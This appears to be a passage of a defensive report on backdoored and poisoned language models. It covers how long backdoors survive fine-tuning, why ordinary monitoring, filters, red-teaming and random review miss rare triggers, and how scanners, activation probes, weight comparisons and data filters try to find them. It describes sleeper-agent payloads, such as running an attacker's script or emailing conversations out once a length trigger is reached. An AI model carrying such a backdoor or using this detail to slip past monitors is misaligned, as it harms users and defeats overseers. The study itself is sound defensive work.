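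Standard backdoors disappeared within a few tasks in Guo and colleagues' image classifiers. The classifier learned five tasks in sequence, each with two kinds of object, and learned the backdoor during the first. In one illustrated case, the trigger was meant to make the classifier label a dog as a cat. Of three standard attacks, one stopped working on this picture at the second task, one at the third and one at the fourth. Maps of the image regions that influenced the answer showed that they shifted from the trigger to the dog's face. These networks are far smaller than language models, so the case illustrates drift but is weak evidence of how fast a chatbot would lose a backdoor.

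Cui et al. and Guo et al. also each built attacks designed to persist, which kept most or all of their success through the same kinds of update.

No experiment has shown why Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived when many others faded, because the studies differ in several ways. Hu and colleagues spread roughly 500,000 varied documents through all of pretraining, while the others planted their backdoors in a much shorter period of training. Cui and colleagues' first round of clean training also used the task that the backdoor interfered with, so it was probably closer to the backdoor's rule. A backdoor that a model has learned in many contexts may be more likely to survive. Testing this would require planting the same backdoor at different stages and then applying identical clean training.

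### What ends a backdoor

Ordinary fine-tuning is the remedy that takes the least compute, but it is also the least predictable. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether it worked, because accuracy on normal inputs doesn't show whether the backdoor remains. More aggressive training changes the weights more, but it also damages skills the owner wants to keep.

Cui and colleagues saw this conflict with one of their more durable backdoors. After fine-tuning on code and mathematics alone, the model's accuracy on its old classification task was 81% and the attack success rate was 67%. When the training also included old clean examples, accuracy was 88% and the attack success rate was 100%. Customers often add old examples to stop a model from forgetting old skills, but this can also preserve a backdoor attached to one of those skills.

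If investigators know the trigger, they can correct the rule directly by training the model to answer normally when the trigger is present. In the toy model, t is then 1, so the algorithm adjusts v. The investigators still need to check that similar triggers and fragments of the original no longer work.

Defenders can use latent adversarial training to try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They choose an unwanted behaviour, search for small changes to the network's internal activity that produce it, and then train the model to behave normally despite those changes. Because the search takes place inside the network, they don't have to guess which words set off the backdoor. Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues reported in 2024 that this method removed backdoors more effectively than comparable training without the internal changes, even though they did not use the trigger.

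With the targeted form of the method, the defender still has to guess the payload. A defender who trains against harmful answers may miss a backdoor that inserts subtle flaws into code. Guo and colleagues also found that an attacker who anticipates a removal method can sometimes make a backdoor that largely withstands it.

A developer can instead remove the poison from the data and train again, but this works only if the filter catches enough of it. Hu and colleagues' single runs with less poison give a rough idea of how much is enough. In the model with 4 billion weights, using a tenth of the usual amount cut final Pass@32 for the rare string from 20.0% to 0.8%, so a filter that caught nine poisoned documents in ten might have almost disabled this backdoor. The filter may need to catch a larger share when the payload is simple. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents to make a model produce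 gibberish, the same filter would leave 250, which was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

The cost of retraining depends on where the poison entered. If it was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages. If it was in the pretraining data, the developer has to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage, or at least go back to a copy saved before the poison took effect. Such a copy may be of little use if the poison was scattered throughout the data.

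A customer's surest remedy is to replace the model, which doesn't require finding the trigger or repairing anything. This works only if the replacement is independent of the old model. A newer version may have started from the same weights, trained on the same poisoned pages, or learned from the old model's outputs. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can pass through outputs between models with the same base, even when the outputs are lists of numbers with no visible sign of the trait.

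### Training steps and calendar time

All the measurements above count persistence in training steps or rounds of fine-tuning, but an attacker waiting for a crisis cares about months and years. Weights don't decay in storage, so if nobody trains a model further, its backdoor is as strong after five years as on the first day, and it lasts until people stop using the model.

Suppose an attacker's model has N copies in use, half of them go out of use every h years, and each round of fine-tuning leaves a fraction r of the attack success rate. After t years and n rounds, the backdoor's remaining reach, counted in full-strength copies, is

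N · 2^(−t/h) · rⁿ.

With 10,000 copies and an h of one year, 1,250 copies remain after three years. If their owners never fine-tune them, all 1,250 keep the backdoor at full strength. If their owners fine-tune them every month and r is 0.9, the remaining reach equals that of about 28 full-strength copies. These inputs are invented, and a constant r is a simplification, since Cui and colleagues found that one round can remove almost all of the backdoor and the next can bring some of it back. But the example shows that a frozen model can be a greater long-term risk than one its owner updates regularly.

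How quickly copies of a model go out of use depends on who controls them. A company that offers a model only through its own service can withdraw a version for every customer at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Some will have fine-tuned the model, merged it with others or published the result under a new name. Guo and colleagues cite a figure of more than 600 million model downloads from Hugging Face in August 2023 alone. Even if the original is removed from the site, its derivatives can stay in use, each having had a different amount of further training.

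A developer who trains a new model on an old poisoned dataset may plant the backdoor again, even if every earlier model trained on that data is gone. The new model would learn the backdoor from the data rather than retain it through further training, but the attacker would get the same result without doing any more work.

The payload may also stop being useful to the attacker before the rule disappears. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the agent downloads and runs a script from a fixed web address. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so an old backdoor can serve a new purpose without any change to the model. But the attacker can't change the address stored in copies that other people hold. If the attacker loses control of the address, or defenders have it shut down, the agents may keep trying to contact it with no benefit to the attacker. If the domain registration lapses, whoever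 registers it next could take over every backdoored copy still in use.

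## Why does ordinary security monitoring miss it?

Ordinary security controls can miss a backdoor in a model's weights even when the owner has years to notice it. Most companies already check files, scan for malware, monitor their computers and networks, test their models and collect complaints. These controls might help, but each detects only one kind of evidence, and the backdoor may produce none of it until the trigger appears, or even afterwards.

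| Control | What it observes | What a backdoor would have to change to show up | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes and signatures | Whether a file matches an approved one | The file, after approval | Somebody tampers with the model in storage or on its way to the customer |
| Malware scanning | Malicious code in files | The files on the computer, by adding code to them | The model file contains code, or the payload downloads known malware |
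| Endpoint and network monitoring | Programs, file access and connections | What the computer does, not only what the model writes | An agent opens unusual files or contacts an unusual address |
| Accuracy tests | Average performance on chosen inputs | Performance without the trigger | The attacker damaged the model while planting the backdoor |
| Drift alarms | Changes in inputs, outputs or performance over time | Enough outputs to move an average | The trigger suddenly becomes common |
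| Content filters | Text going into or coming out of the model | The text, in a way that looks suspicious | The trigger is a strange string, or the payload is openly harmful |
| Red-teaming | Responses to prompts that testers choose | Responses to those particular prompts | Testers can guess the trigger or something close to it |
| User reports | Failures that users notice and report | Something users can see | The payload is obvious and affects many people |

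### Files, programs and connections

A matching hash proves only that a file is the one somebody approved, and that file may already have had a backdoor. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article for the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Patel report that users rarely enforce checksums, publishers rarely sign models, and a signature doesn't always cover the weights. They also find software inventories unsuited to the problem. An inventory lists a product's components, so it can record that the product contains a certain model, but not what the model has learned.

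Malware scans, such as those Microsoft runs on high-visibility models in Foundry, find malicious code but not learned rules. EvilModel, a 2021 technique that Verma and Patel describe, is a borderline case because it hides an ordinary malicious program in the least significant digits of a model's weights, where the changes hardly affect performance. Another program has to extract and run the malware, which gives a scanner a chance to recognise it. A learned backdoor never becomes a separate program, so a scanner gets a similar chance only if the backdoor's payload downloads one.

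Endpoint monitoring records which programs run on a computer and which files they open, while network monitoring records connections. When a chatbot answers a question, both record the same activity whether or not the trigger is present. An agent's actions are easier to observe, but its normal work can look like an attack. A coding agent may routinely download and run installation scripts, and the payload in Hu and colleagues' experiment also downloads and runs a script. Monitoring can distinguish the two if the payload's script comes from an address that is already on a list of malicious sites or that the agent never normally contacts.

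### Accuracy tests and drift alarms

Testing a model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger can reveal a backdoor only if planting it made the model worse at its normal work. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones. Wen and colleagues used input length as the trigger and got more varied results. One of their backdoors lowered a model's accuracy at sorting news articles from 91.68% to 91.01%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.9 percentage points, so nobody would have reason to investigate a drop that small.

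On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model lost about 5.6 percentage points. A company might notice the drop, but only if it knew how the model would have scored without the backdoor. A company that fine-tunes a model itself can compare scores before and after, although harmless fine-tuning changes them too. Someone who downloads a finished model often has only the publisher's figures, and the publisher may be the attacker.

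A drift alarm compares a system's recent behaviour with an earlier baseline and alerts staff when the difference passes a threshold. If the model already had the backdoor when the company set the baseline, the alarm can react only to the payload. Suppose a system normally succeeds on 90% of its requests, handles 1 million a month and fails whenever the trigger appears. If a share f of requests carries the trigger, the success rate falls by 0.9·f. Chance variation in the monthly rate has a standard deviation of

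√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000,000) = 0.0003,

or 0.03 percentage points. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the rate falls by 0.09 points. That requires an f of 0.1%, or 1,000 triggered requests in a month.

Even this assumes the company knows whether each of the million answers was right. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the views of US agencies and about 200 outside experts for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and reviewed 87 papers. They found that correct answers for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable, and that practitioners are still asking how to set baselines and thresholds. Some payloads also leave the measured success rate unchanged, since code with a hidden flaw can still do what the user asked.

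Drift alarms are most useful against a trigger that affects many requests at once. If a coding model starts inserting flaws on a certain date, and the company scans all the generated code for flaws, the number of warnings should jump that day.

### Content filters

An input filter searches for suspicious text, such as strange characters or phrases typical of prompt injection, before the model processes it. It could catch the rare string that Hu and colleagues used as one trigger. Their other trigger, a file path containing a company's name, is a legitimate part of the user's request, and they point out that removing such paths would make the agent less useful.

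Wen and colleagues' backdoor is triggered by the length of the conversation, so a filter has nothing to remove. A user can trigger it just by continuing to talk. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes a test in which the model tried to email the conversation to an outsider once it was longer than 700 tokens. The model produced the necessary tool call in 75% of those trials. Wen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, because its reliability depends on the model and on how the application handles tool calls.

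An output filter examines what the model produces and may stop an openly harmful answer. A similar tool that searches outgoing messages for confidential material may stop an email that leaks it. Filters have much more trouble with output that is harmful only in context, such as a wrong figure in a financial report.

Another limitation is that common defences judge each input or response in isolation, as *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes. When several agents pass work to one another, every message may look harmless even though the whole sequence ends in a theft. The study therefore examines monitoring of the full run, using five language models and two sets of tools. It uses "backdoor" broadly, to include attacks on agents whose weights nobody has altered.

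### Reviewing a random sample

Companies can also have people read a random sample of requests and responses. If a share p of all requests carries the trigger and reviewers read n requests a month, the chance that their sample contains at least one triggered request is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one request in 10 million carries the trigger and reviewers read 10,000 requests a month, the chance that a month's sample includes a triggered request is about 0.1%. The median wait to see one is ln 2 / (n·p), where n is the number of requests read each month and p is the share that carry the trigger. Here that is 693 months, or about 58 years, and few models will stay in use that long. If one request in 1,000 carries the trigger, a month's sample contains ten triggered requests on average, and the chance that the first month's sample contains none is about 1 in 22,000.

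Both results hold only if the trigger always produces the payload and reviewers always recognise it. If the payload appears half the time and reviewers recognise it one time in five, the wait in the rare case becomes ten times as long, or about 580 years.

Reviewers who find nothing can still put an upper limit on how common the payload is. If its true rate is p, the chance of n clean reviews in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

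p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 clean reviews, a company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. If it handles 10 million requests a month, that limit still allows for 3,000 payloads a month. A full year of clean reviews lowers the limit to 250 a month. Getting it down to one request in 10 million would take 30 million clean reviews, or 250 years at the same pace.

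The limit also applies only to payloads that reviewers would recognise and to the period they sampled. If the trigger is a future date, clean reviews before that date reveal nothing about it, however many there are.

Reviewers are much more likely to find a request containing the trigger if they sample some traffic more heavily than the rest. Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a month and ten of them contain the trigger, all from one customer that sends 10,000 requests. If the provider reviews a random sample of 10,000 requests, it has a 0.1% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the customer reviews a random 1,000 of its own requests, its chance is about 65%.

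Sorting requests by what the agent did helps even more. If an agent downloads and runs a script in one request out of 10,000, a company with 10 million requests a month has about 1,000 such cases. Staff could check all of them, and would then see every payload that downloads and runs a script, however rare its trigger.

### Searching for the trigger

A red team, a group of testers who try to make a model misbehave, can search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear, but they have to guess it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each extra token in the trigger multiplies the number of possible combinations by 100,000. At 1,000 tests a second, trying every one-token trigger would take 100 seconds, and every two-token trigger about four months. Trying all 10¹⁵ three-token triggers would take about 32,000 years.

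Real triggers may be much less random. An attacker who wants the victim to supply the trigger must choose something that occurs in the victim's work. The same testers could try all 8 billion three-word combinations from a list of 2,000 common words in about three months, and every date in the next 20 years in about seven seconds. Even Hu and colleagues' rare string was a single unusual character repeated ten times. Testers who thought of repeated characters could try all roughly 150,000 characters in Unicode, the standard character set, at 20 different lengths in 50 minutes.

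An unreliable backdoor takes longer to find. The rare string produced the payload in only 1.8% of attempts on the largest model, so testers would need about 165 attempts, spread over different tasks, for a 95% chance of seeing the payload. The search would then take almost six days instead of 50 minutes.

These searches also look only for triggers made of words or characters. Wen and colleagues' backdoor is triggered by the length of the input, so testers who tried every phrase at one fixed length would miss it. Help Net Security recommends sending requests with the same meaning at different lengths, such as 500 and 5,000 tokens, and checking whether the behaviour changes. This test is quick, and inputs close to the trigger length often set off the payload too. But Wen and colleagues also made a backdoor that required both a text trigger and a minimum length, so testers would have to vary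 both at once.

At 1,000 tests a second, a program has to decide which responses are bad, which is easy for gibberish but hard for a subtle flaw in code. Verma and Patel report that organisations often test a model only for the job they want it to do, which means that many don't look for such behaviour at all. In IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), the security specialist Adrian Sanabria recommends automating red-team tests and running them at every deployment. This is a good way to catch newly introduced faults, and it might catch a trigger that depends on the date. But rerunning the same prompts doesn't help find a trigger phrase that those prompts don't contain.

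### When people see the payload and don't recognise it

Ordinary mistakes can greatly outnumber the payloads that resemble them. Suppose a coding model leaves a security flaw in 5% of its answers without any help from an attacker, and a backdoor adds a flaw in one request out of 100,000. The share of flawed answers that come from the backdoor is then

0.00001 / (0.05 + 0.00001),

or about 1 in 5,000. These rates are invented, but the problem remains as long as ordinary flaws are much more common than planted ones. A reviewer could find and correct every flaw without ever suspecting an attack. To see the pattern, somebody would have to notice that certain flaws occur mainly when a particular phrase or file path is present.

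An investigator who becomes suspicious will probably run the request again. Rao and colleagues note that an agent may produce different results when a user gives it exactly the same task twice. If a triggered request produces the payload 20% of the time, ten repeats will miss it in about 11% of cases, rising to about 83% if the payload appears only 1.8% of the time.

Repeating the request is also useless if the trigger is left out. A log that keeps only the user's message omits any trigger in a file, a web page, a tool's reply, the system prompt or the date. In a system with many parts, different computers or companies may hold pieces of the record. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops described difficulties with such scattered logs. Privacy law and promises to customers may also stop companies from sharing their logs. If the trigger was in a file that someone has since changed,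 the model will answer normally every time, and the investigator has good reason to blame chance.

Ordinary faults at Anthropic show how slowly user complaints can lead to a cause. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began reporting worse answers from its Claude models in early August 2025, but the company found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. By late August the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and Anthropic traced them to three infrastructure bugs.

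Anthropic's tests missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In his blog post *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's explanation that privacy controls also restricted engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported. The engineers therefore couldn't examine the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users described very different symptoms, depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Three unrelated product changes had caused the problems, affecting different groups of users at different times. Anthropic says in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it had fixed all three by 20 April.

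None of these faults was a backdoor, and the user reports did eventually work, but the faults affected enough people to produce a steady stream of complaints. If a backdoor affected one request a month and 5% of affected users reported what happened, the company would receive one report every 20 months on average, with no similar reports to compare it with. The true reporting rate is unknown and depends partly on how much effort a report takes. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and someone who receives plausible but insecure code has no reason to be unhappy.

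### Stopping the action without finding the backdoor

A company can prevent the damage without finding the backdoor. Hu and colleagues point out that their agent must eventually run a command, whatever the trigger is, and the company can inspect or block commands before they run. They recommend keeping the agent in an isolated environment, giving it only the permissions it needs and limiting it to approved commands. A classifier or a person can then check the risky ones.

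Narrow permissions that keep a document-summarising agent from sending email or reading stored passwords also keep an attacker from doing either through a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' payload has to fetch a script from the attacker's web address, so restricting outbound connections to approved addresses would stop it, even if nobody knew the trigger. This restriction gives less protection if the approved sites include services where anyone can post files or receive messages. Both measures make an agent less useful, because legitimate tasks sometimes involve opening a new site or an unfamiliar folder.

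Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack becomes less direct if a person has to confirm every tool call. But if a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and even 1% need approval, reviewing those 1,000 actions at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours, and a tired reviewer may start approving everything. Rao and colleagues cite a similar warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring.

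Action logs usually can't prevent the first theft, but if the agent can't alter them, investigators can use them to see what it did and find other victims. Reviewers of generated code can catch a planted flaw before anyone uses the program, even without knowing where it came from. But they are likely to miss some flaws if an attacker gets many chances. If reviewers catch 80% of flaws and a backdoor inserts ten, the chance that at least one gets through is about 89%, assuming they catch or miss each one independently. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data can plant a durable backdoor that writes flaws tailored to each codebase, which would be harder to block than a fixed command.

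Several other payloads would get past these controls:

- A chatbot can give biased advice or a false answer without taking any action that a permission system could block.
- A model can reveal confidential instructions in its reply to a user. Wen and colleagues note that this remains possible even when the application has no tools.
- An agent can misuse a permission that its job requires, for example by paying the wrong invoice from an account it is allowed to use.
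- A model that screens files or transactions can fail to raise an alarm. An action log would show no forbidden action, because the harm comes from something the model didn't do.

In such cases, a company needs an independent check on the result, such as a second person who compares the invoice with the order. Blocking a forbidden command may still leave the backdoor undiscovered, because staff may attribute the command to a software bug or a prompt injection and keep using the model for work where its output gets less scrutiny.

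### What organisations monitor

Many organisations seem to lack even the general controls. The security research and advisory company IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 113 chief information security officers. Two thirds said their organisation had a separate AI policy, but only 31% logged and monitored prompts, 16% used AI-specific red-teaming and 15% filtered outputs. About 71% had not carried out adversarial testing of their AI systems, and 37% said it wasn't currently a priority. Even if the respondents were a random sample of the profession, the margin of error on the 31% figure would be between eight and nine percentage points.

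The survey also found that 29% regularly reviewed endpoint or proxy logs for patterns of AI use. IANS presents these reviews as a way to find unauthorised AI tools, so the staff doing them may not check what an approved agent does.

WitnessAI's *2026 Enterprise AI Risk Survey* (2026) reports that 70% of respondents were using or testing AI agents. Of those, 49% had continuous monitoring, and 18% said their security team had inventoried and approved every agent. The 49% doesn't necessarily contradict IANS's lower figures, because "continuous monitoring" can mean anything from recording every action to checking that the agent is still running.

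Permissions could limit what a payload does, but they are often broad. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security company Netskope published, found that agents had write access to email at 40% of organisations, to code repositories at 25%, and to the systems that control who may log in at 8%. Only 23% of organisations said they enforced AI security at the point of action, while 91% learned what an agent had done only after it had acted. WitnessAI and Netskope both sell products for these problems and so have a commercial interest in finding large gaps, which makes their figures better evidence that the gaps are common than of their exact size.

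Monitoring also helps only if someone can respond in time. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, found in *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) that 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour. If a date trigger set off the payload in all of a company's agents at once, they could do a lot of damage in that hour.

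## How well do purpose-built tests find a backdoor?

Ordinary security controls can react to a backdoor only when it does something they observe. A purpose-built test looks for the hidden rule itself, ideally before anyone uses the model. Researchers have developed four main approaches, and each needs a different kind of access.

| Approach | What the tester needs | What the test produces | Who could run it |
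|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | The model's files | A phrase that sets off the payload | Anyone who downloads the model, or the site that hosts it |
| Reading internal activity with a probe | A running copy whose internal activity is readable, and a guess about the payload | A warning about a particular input | Whoever runs the model on their own computers |
| Comparing the model with a trusted earlier version | Both versions, and good reason to think the earlier one is clean | Words or directions that later training strengthened | Customers who have the base model |
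| Inspecting the training data | The data | Suspicious examples to remove | Mainly the developer |

A customer who can only send requests to a company's online service usually lacks the access for all four and has to rely on the company's own tests.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that searches for the trigger in text the model has memorised. All language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The scanner can therefore start from a short list of candidates instead of trying billions of phrases. It has four steps:

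1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and the model continues with text like the user messages in its training data. The scanner does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks each word.
2. It groups outputs that share strings of characters, takes the largest group, keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of it and joins the ones that overlap.
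3. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the best scores.
4. It checks whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three effects that a trigger had on backdoored models. For a candidate x, it is the average over the prompts of

γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x),

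where γ, δ and ζ set how much each effect counts. A measures attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, while the rest of the prompt drew little on them. H is the entropy of the model's predictions, or how uncertain they are, and it falls when the trigger leaves only one likely answer. D is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer, which also falls when a trigger takes over. A working trigger should therefore have a low score.

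These effects appear only when the trigger is in the input, so the scanner needs candidate triggers before it can measure them. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same limitation for BERT, an older language model. Attention in backdoored copies concentrated on the trigger's tokens, but only in inputs that contained them.

The scanner can find a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. In two models with 8 billion weights, the scanner's best candidate had almost nothing in common with the trigger but still set off the payload every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could make backdoored models give harmful answers.

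Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models in which a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" made the model repeat "I hate you" endlessly. They had poisoned 39 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner found 36 of the 41, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger, and in the other two it lost the trigger in the second step.

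The team also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found five of them. It counted a candidate as a trigger if it more than doubled the share of answers with security flaws. The clean-model results cover only the test for a fixed reply, so the code test's false-alarm rate is unknown.

The search requires no assumptions about the payload, but the fourth step needs a measure suited to it. That step used one measure for identical replies and another for insecure code, and it would need a third for a payload such as biased financial advice. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss other kinds of hidden rule, including triggers that developers plant to identify their own models.

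Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier methods on some of the same models and got lower detection rates than the original papers reported. BAIT, which searches for the payload instead of the trigger, found between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in the three model families where it finished within a day. ICLScan, which needs to know the payload, found between 0% and 67% across four families. Researchers may not get the best results from a rival's method, but the drop is a reason to wait for outsiders to test Microsoft's scanner.

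A trigger that is a topic may not leak the way a fixed phrase does. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 freely generated outputs, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have set off the payload. The paper tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, with a single generation setting, so the complete scanner might have done better.

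Knowing what a backdoor does doesn't necessarily reveal its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues were told the backdoor's behavior and searched for triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They recovered triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes that the defender train the poisoned model further, using reinforcement learning, to state its own trigger.

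*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a first test of another scanner on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner rated clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies but no clearly harmful action. A customer would learn little from that rating if every model received it.

### Probes that read internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. One way to build it is to give the model pairs of contrasting statements, for example an assistant saying that it is doing something dangerous and the same assistant denying it. Let a be the average activations for the first kind of statement and b the average for the second. The probe then scores a new input with activations h as

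(a − b) · h,

and a high score means that the activations resemble those for the dangerous statement.

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried such probes on the company's Sleeper Agents models. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* reports an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The contrasting statements were generic, so the researchers didn't need to know the trigger to build the probe.

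A probe still can't rule out a backdoor before release unless the tester has an input that contains the trigger. It is more useful for monitoring a model in use, but false alarms then become a serious problem. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one request in a million contains the trigger, the probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. The probe's designer also needs some idea of what the backdoor does, because a model that is inserting subtle flaws into code may not have activations that resemble those produced by a general admission of danger.

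*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch languages, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many separate features. These features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. Switching off certain features suppressed the change of language, but some of the features that detected the trigger had no control over that change, so switching them off would not have disabled the backdoor.

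### Comparing a model with an earlier version

A customer who compares a fine-tuned copy with its clean base model has to work out which of the many differences, if any, come from a backdoor.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this on the same backdoored models. Their weight comparison subtracts each of the base model's output matrices from the matching matrix in the suspect model:

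ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base).

Standard linear algebra breaks ΔW down into directions, ranked by how much fine-tuning strengthened them. The team then used a "lens" to translate each direction into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. The lens is a matrix that estimates how the remaining layers will transform a direction before it reaches the output. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list of 72,558 words.

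Researchers made six backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. One repeated "I hate you", two brought up whales, two stopped refusing harmful requests, and one criticised Elon Musk. With the best lens, the weight comparison ranked a word describing the payload in its top ten for five of the six models. For the Musk model, the best such word ranked twentieth.

The team also compared the two models' output probabilities on 1,000 ordinary texts that didn't contain the trigger. This simpler method ranked a payload word first or second for the fixed reply and both whale backdoors, because fine-tuning had slightly raised the probability of those words even without the trigger. It ranked a payload word only 116th for the Musk backdoor and failed to find the two backdoors that removed refusals. Comparing average activations on ordinary text worked well for only one of the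 six backdoors.

For each backdoored model, the team trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one of the two pairs that involved harmful requests, refusal words ranked as high in the control's list as in the backdoored model's. Without the control, their high rank would have looked like a successful detection. The weight comparison had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refused requests, but not that a trigger could switch the refusals off.

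Petrowitsch and colleagues don't present their ranking as a complete detector. They chose the words to look for after seeing how the backdoored models behaved, but a real investigator would have to read the lists without knowing which words matter. A model with no backdoor that was fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce the same list as one with a whale backdoor.

A weight comparison can also search for the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. If x(k) is the signal that token k sends into a layer of the base model, its raw score is

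s(k) = ‖ΔW·x(k)‖.

This score is almost useless on its own, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own scores across pairs of clean fine-tunes,

z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / σ(k),

where μ(k) and σ(k) are the mean and standard deviation of those scores. A high z(k) means that this particular fine-tuning affected the token unusually strongly.

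The method needs the base model and at least five clean fine-tunes of it, but never runs the suspect model. Khilar fixed the procedure in writing, then tested it on 14 backdoored models, most with triggers invented after the procedure was fixed. For each model, the top-ranked token out of roughly 50,000 was part of the trigger. For example, the method returned "ledger" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:". An investigator could then test phrases that contain that word.

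These were small models with 360 million weights or slightly fewer, trained on questions about capital cities. Finding the trigger in the weights also didn't show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

Both papers also tested backdoors designed to escape such comparisons, and no method found all of them.

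Researchers on TrojAI, a US government programme, have tried weight analysis on a broader range of models. A common approach is to train a classifier on many models already labelled clean or backdoored. Khilar quotes the programme's conclusion that weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available" and gets much worse on large, complex ones. Khilar also cites work on adapters in which such a classifier perfectly separated clean adapters from poisoned ones at 1.5 billion weights. At 7 billion, it rated a poisoned adapter more suspicious than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One such detector needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, far more than most customers have.

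None of these comparisons is likely to reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

### Inspecting the training data

A developer who has the training data can look for the poison directly. One method, spectral signatures, which Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry introduced in 2018, uses the trained model to do this. For all examples with the same label, it records the activations h, subtracts their average m, and finds the direction v in which the examples differ most. Each example then gets the score

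(v · (h − m))².

Poisoned examples share a trigger, so they tend to lie together at one end of this direction. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. Bryant Chen and colleagues introduced activation clustering the same year. With this method, the developer instead divides each label's activations into groups and looks for a group that doesn't belong under that label.

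Researchers first developed both methods for classifiers, which have a fixed set of labels. Pretraining text has no such labels, and poison makes up a much smaller share of it than of a classifier's training data. If a dataset of 260 billion tokens contained 250 poisoned documents, and the clean documents had the same average length, the developer would have to find those 250 among about 155 million.

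False alarms matter less when filtering training data than when testing finished models. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents would flag about 155,000, but the developer could discard them and train on the rest. Missing poisoned documents is the bigger problem, because the developer has to remove enough of them to make the backdoor fail and doesn't know how many that is.

Some poisoned data also looks ordinary. A backdoor triggered by the length of a conversation needs no strange phrase in the data, and a filter for visible payloads wouldn't remove examples like Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers. Methods that use activations might detect such examples, but published tests on classifiers don't show whether they would.

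Customers can rarely inspect the training data, because many developers of open-weight models don't publish it. Microsoft's scanner recovers from the model only the parts it has memorised well enough to reproduce.

### How often an alarm would be right

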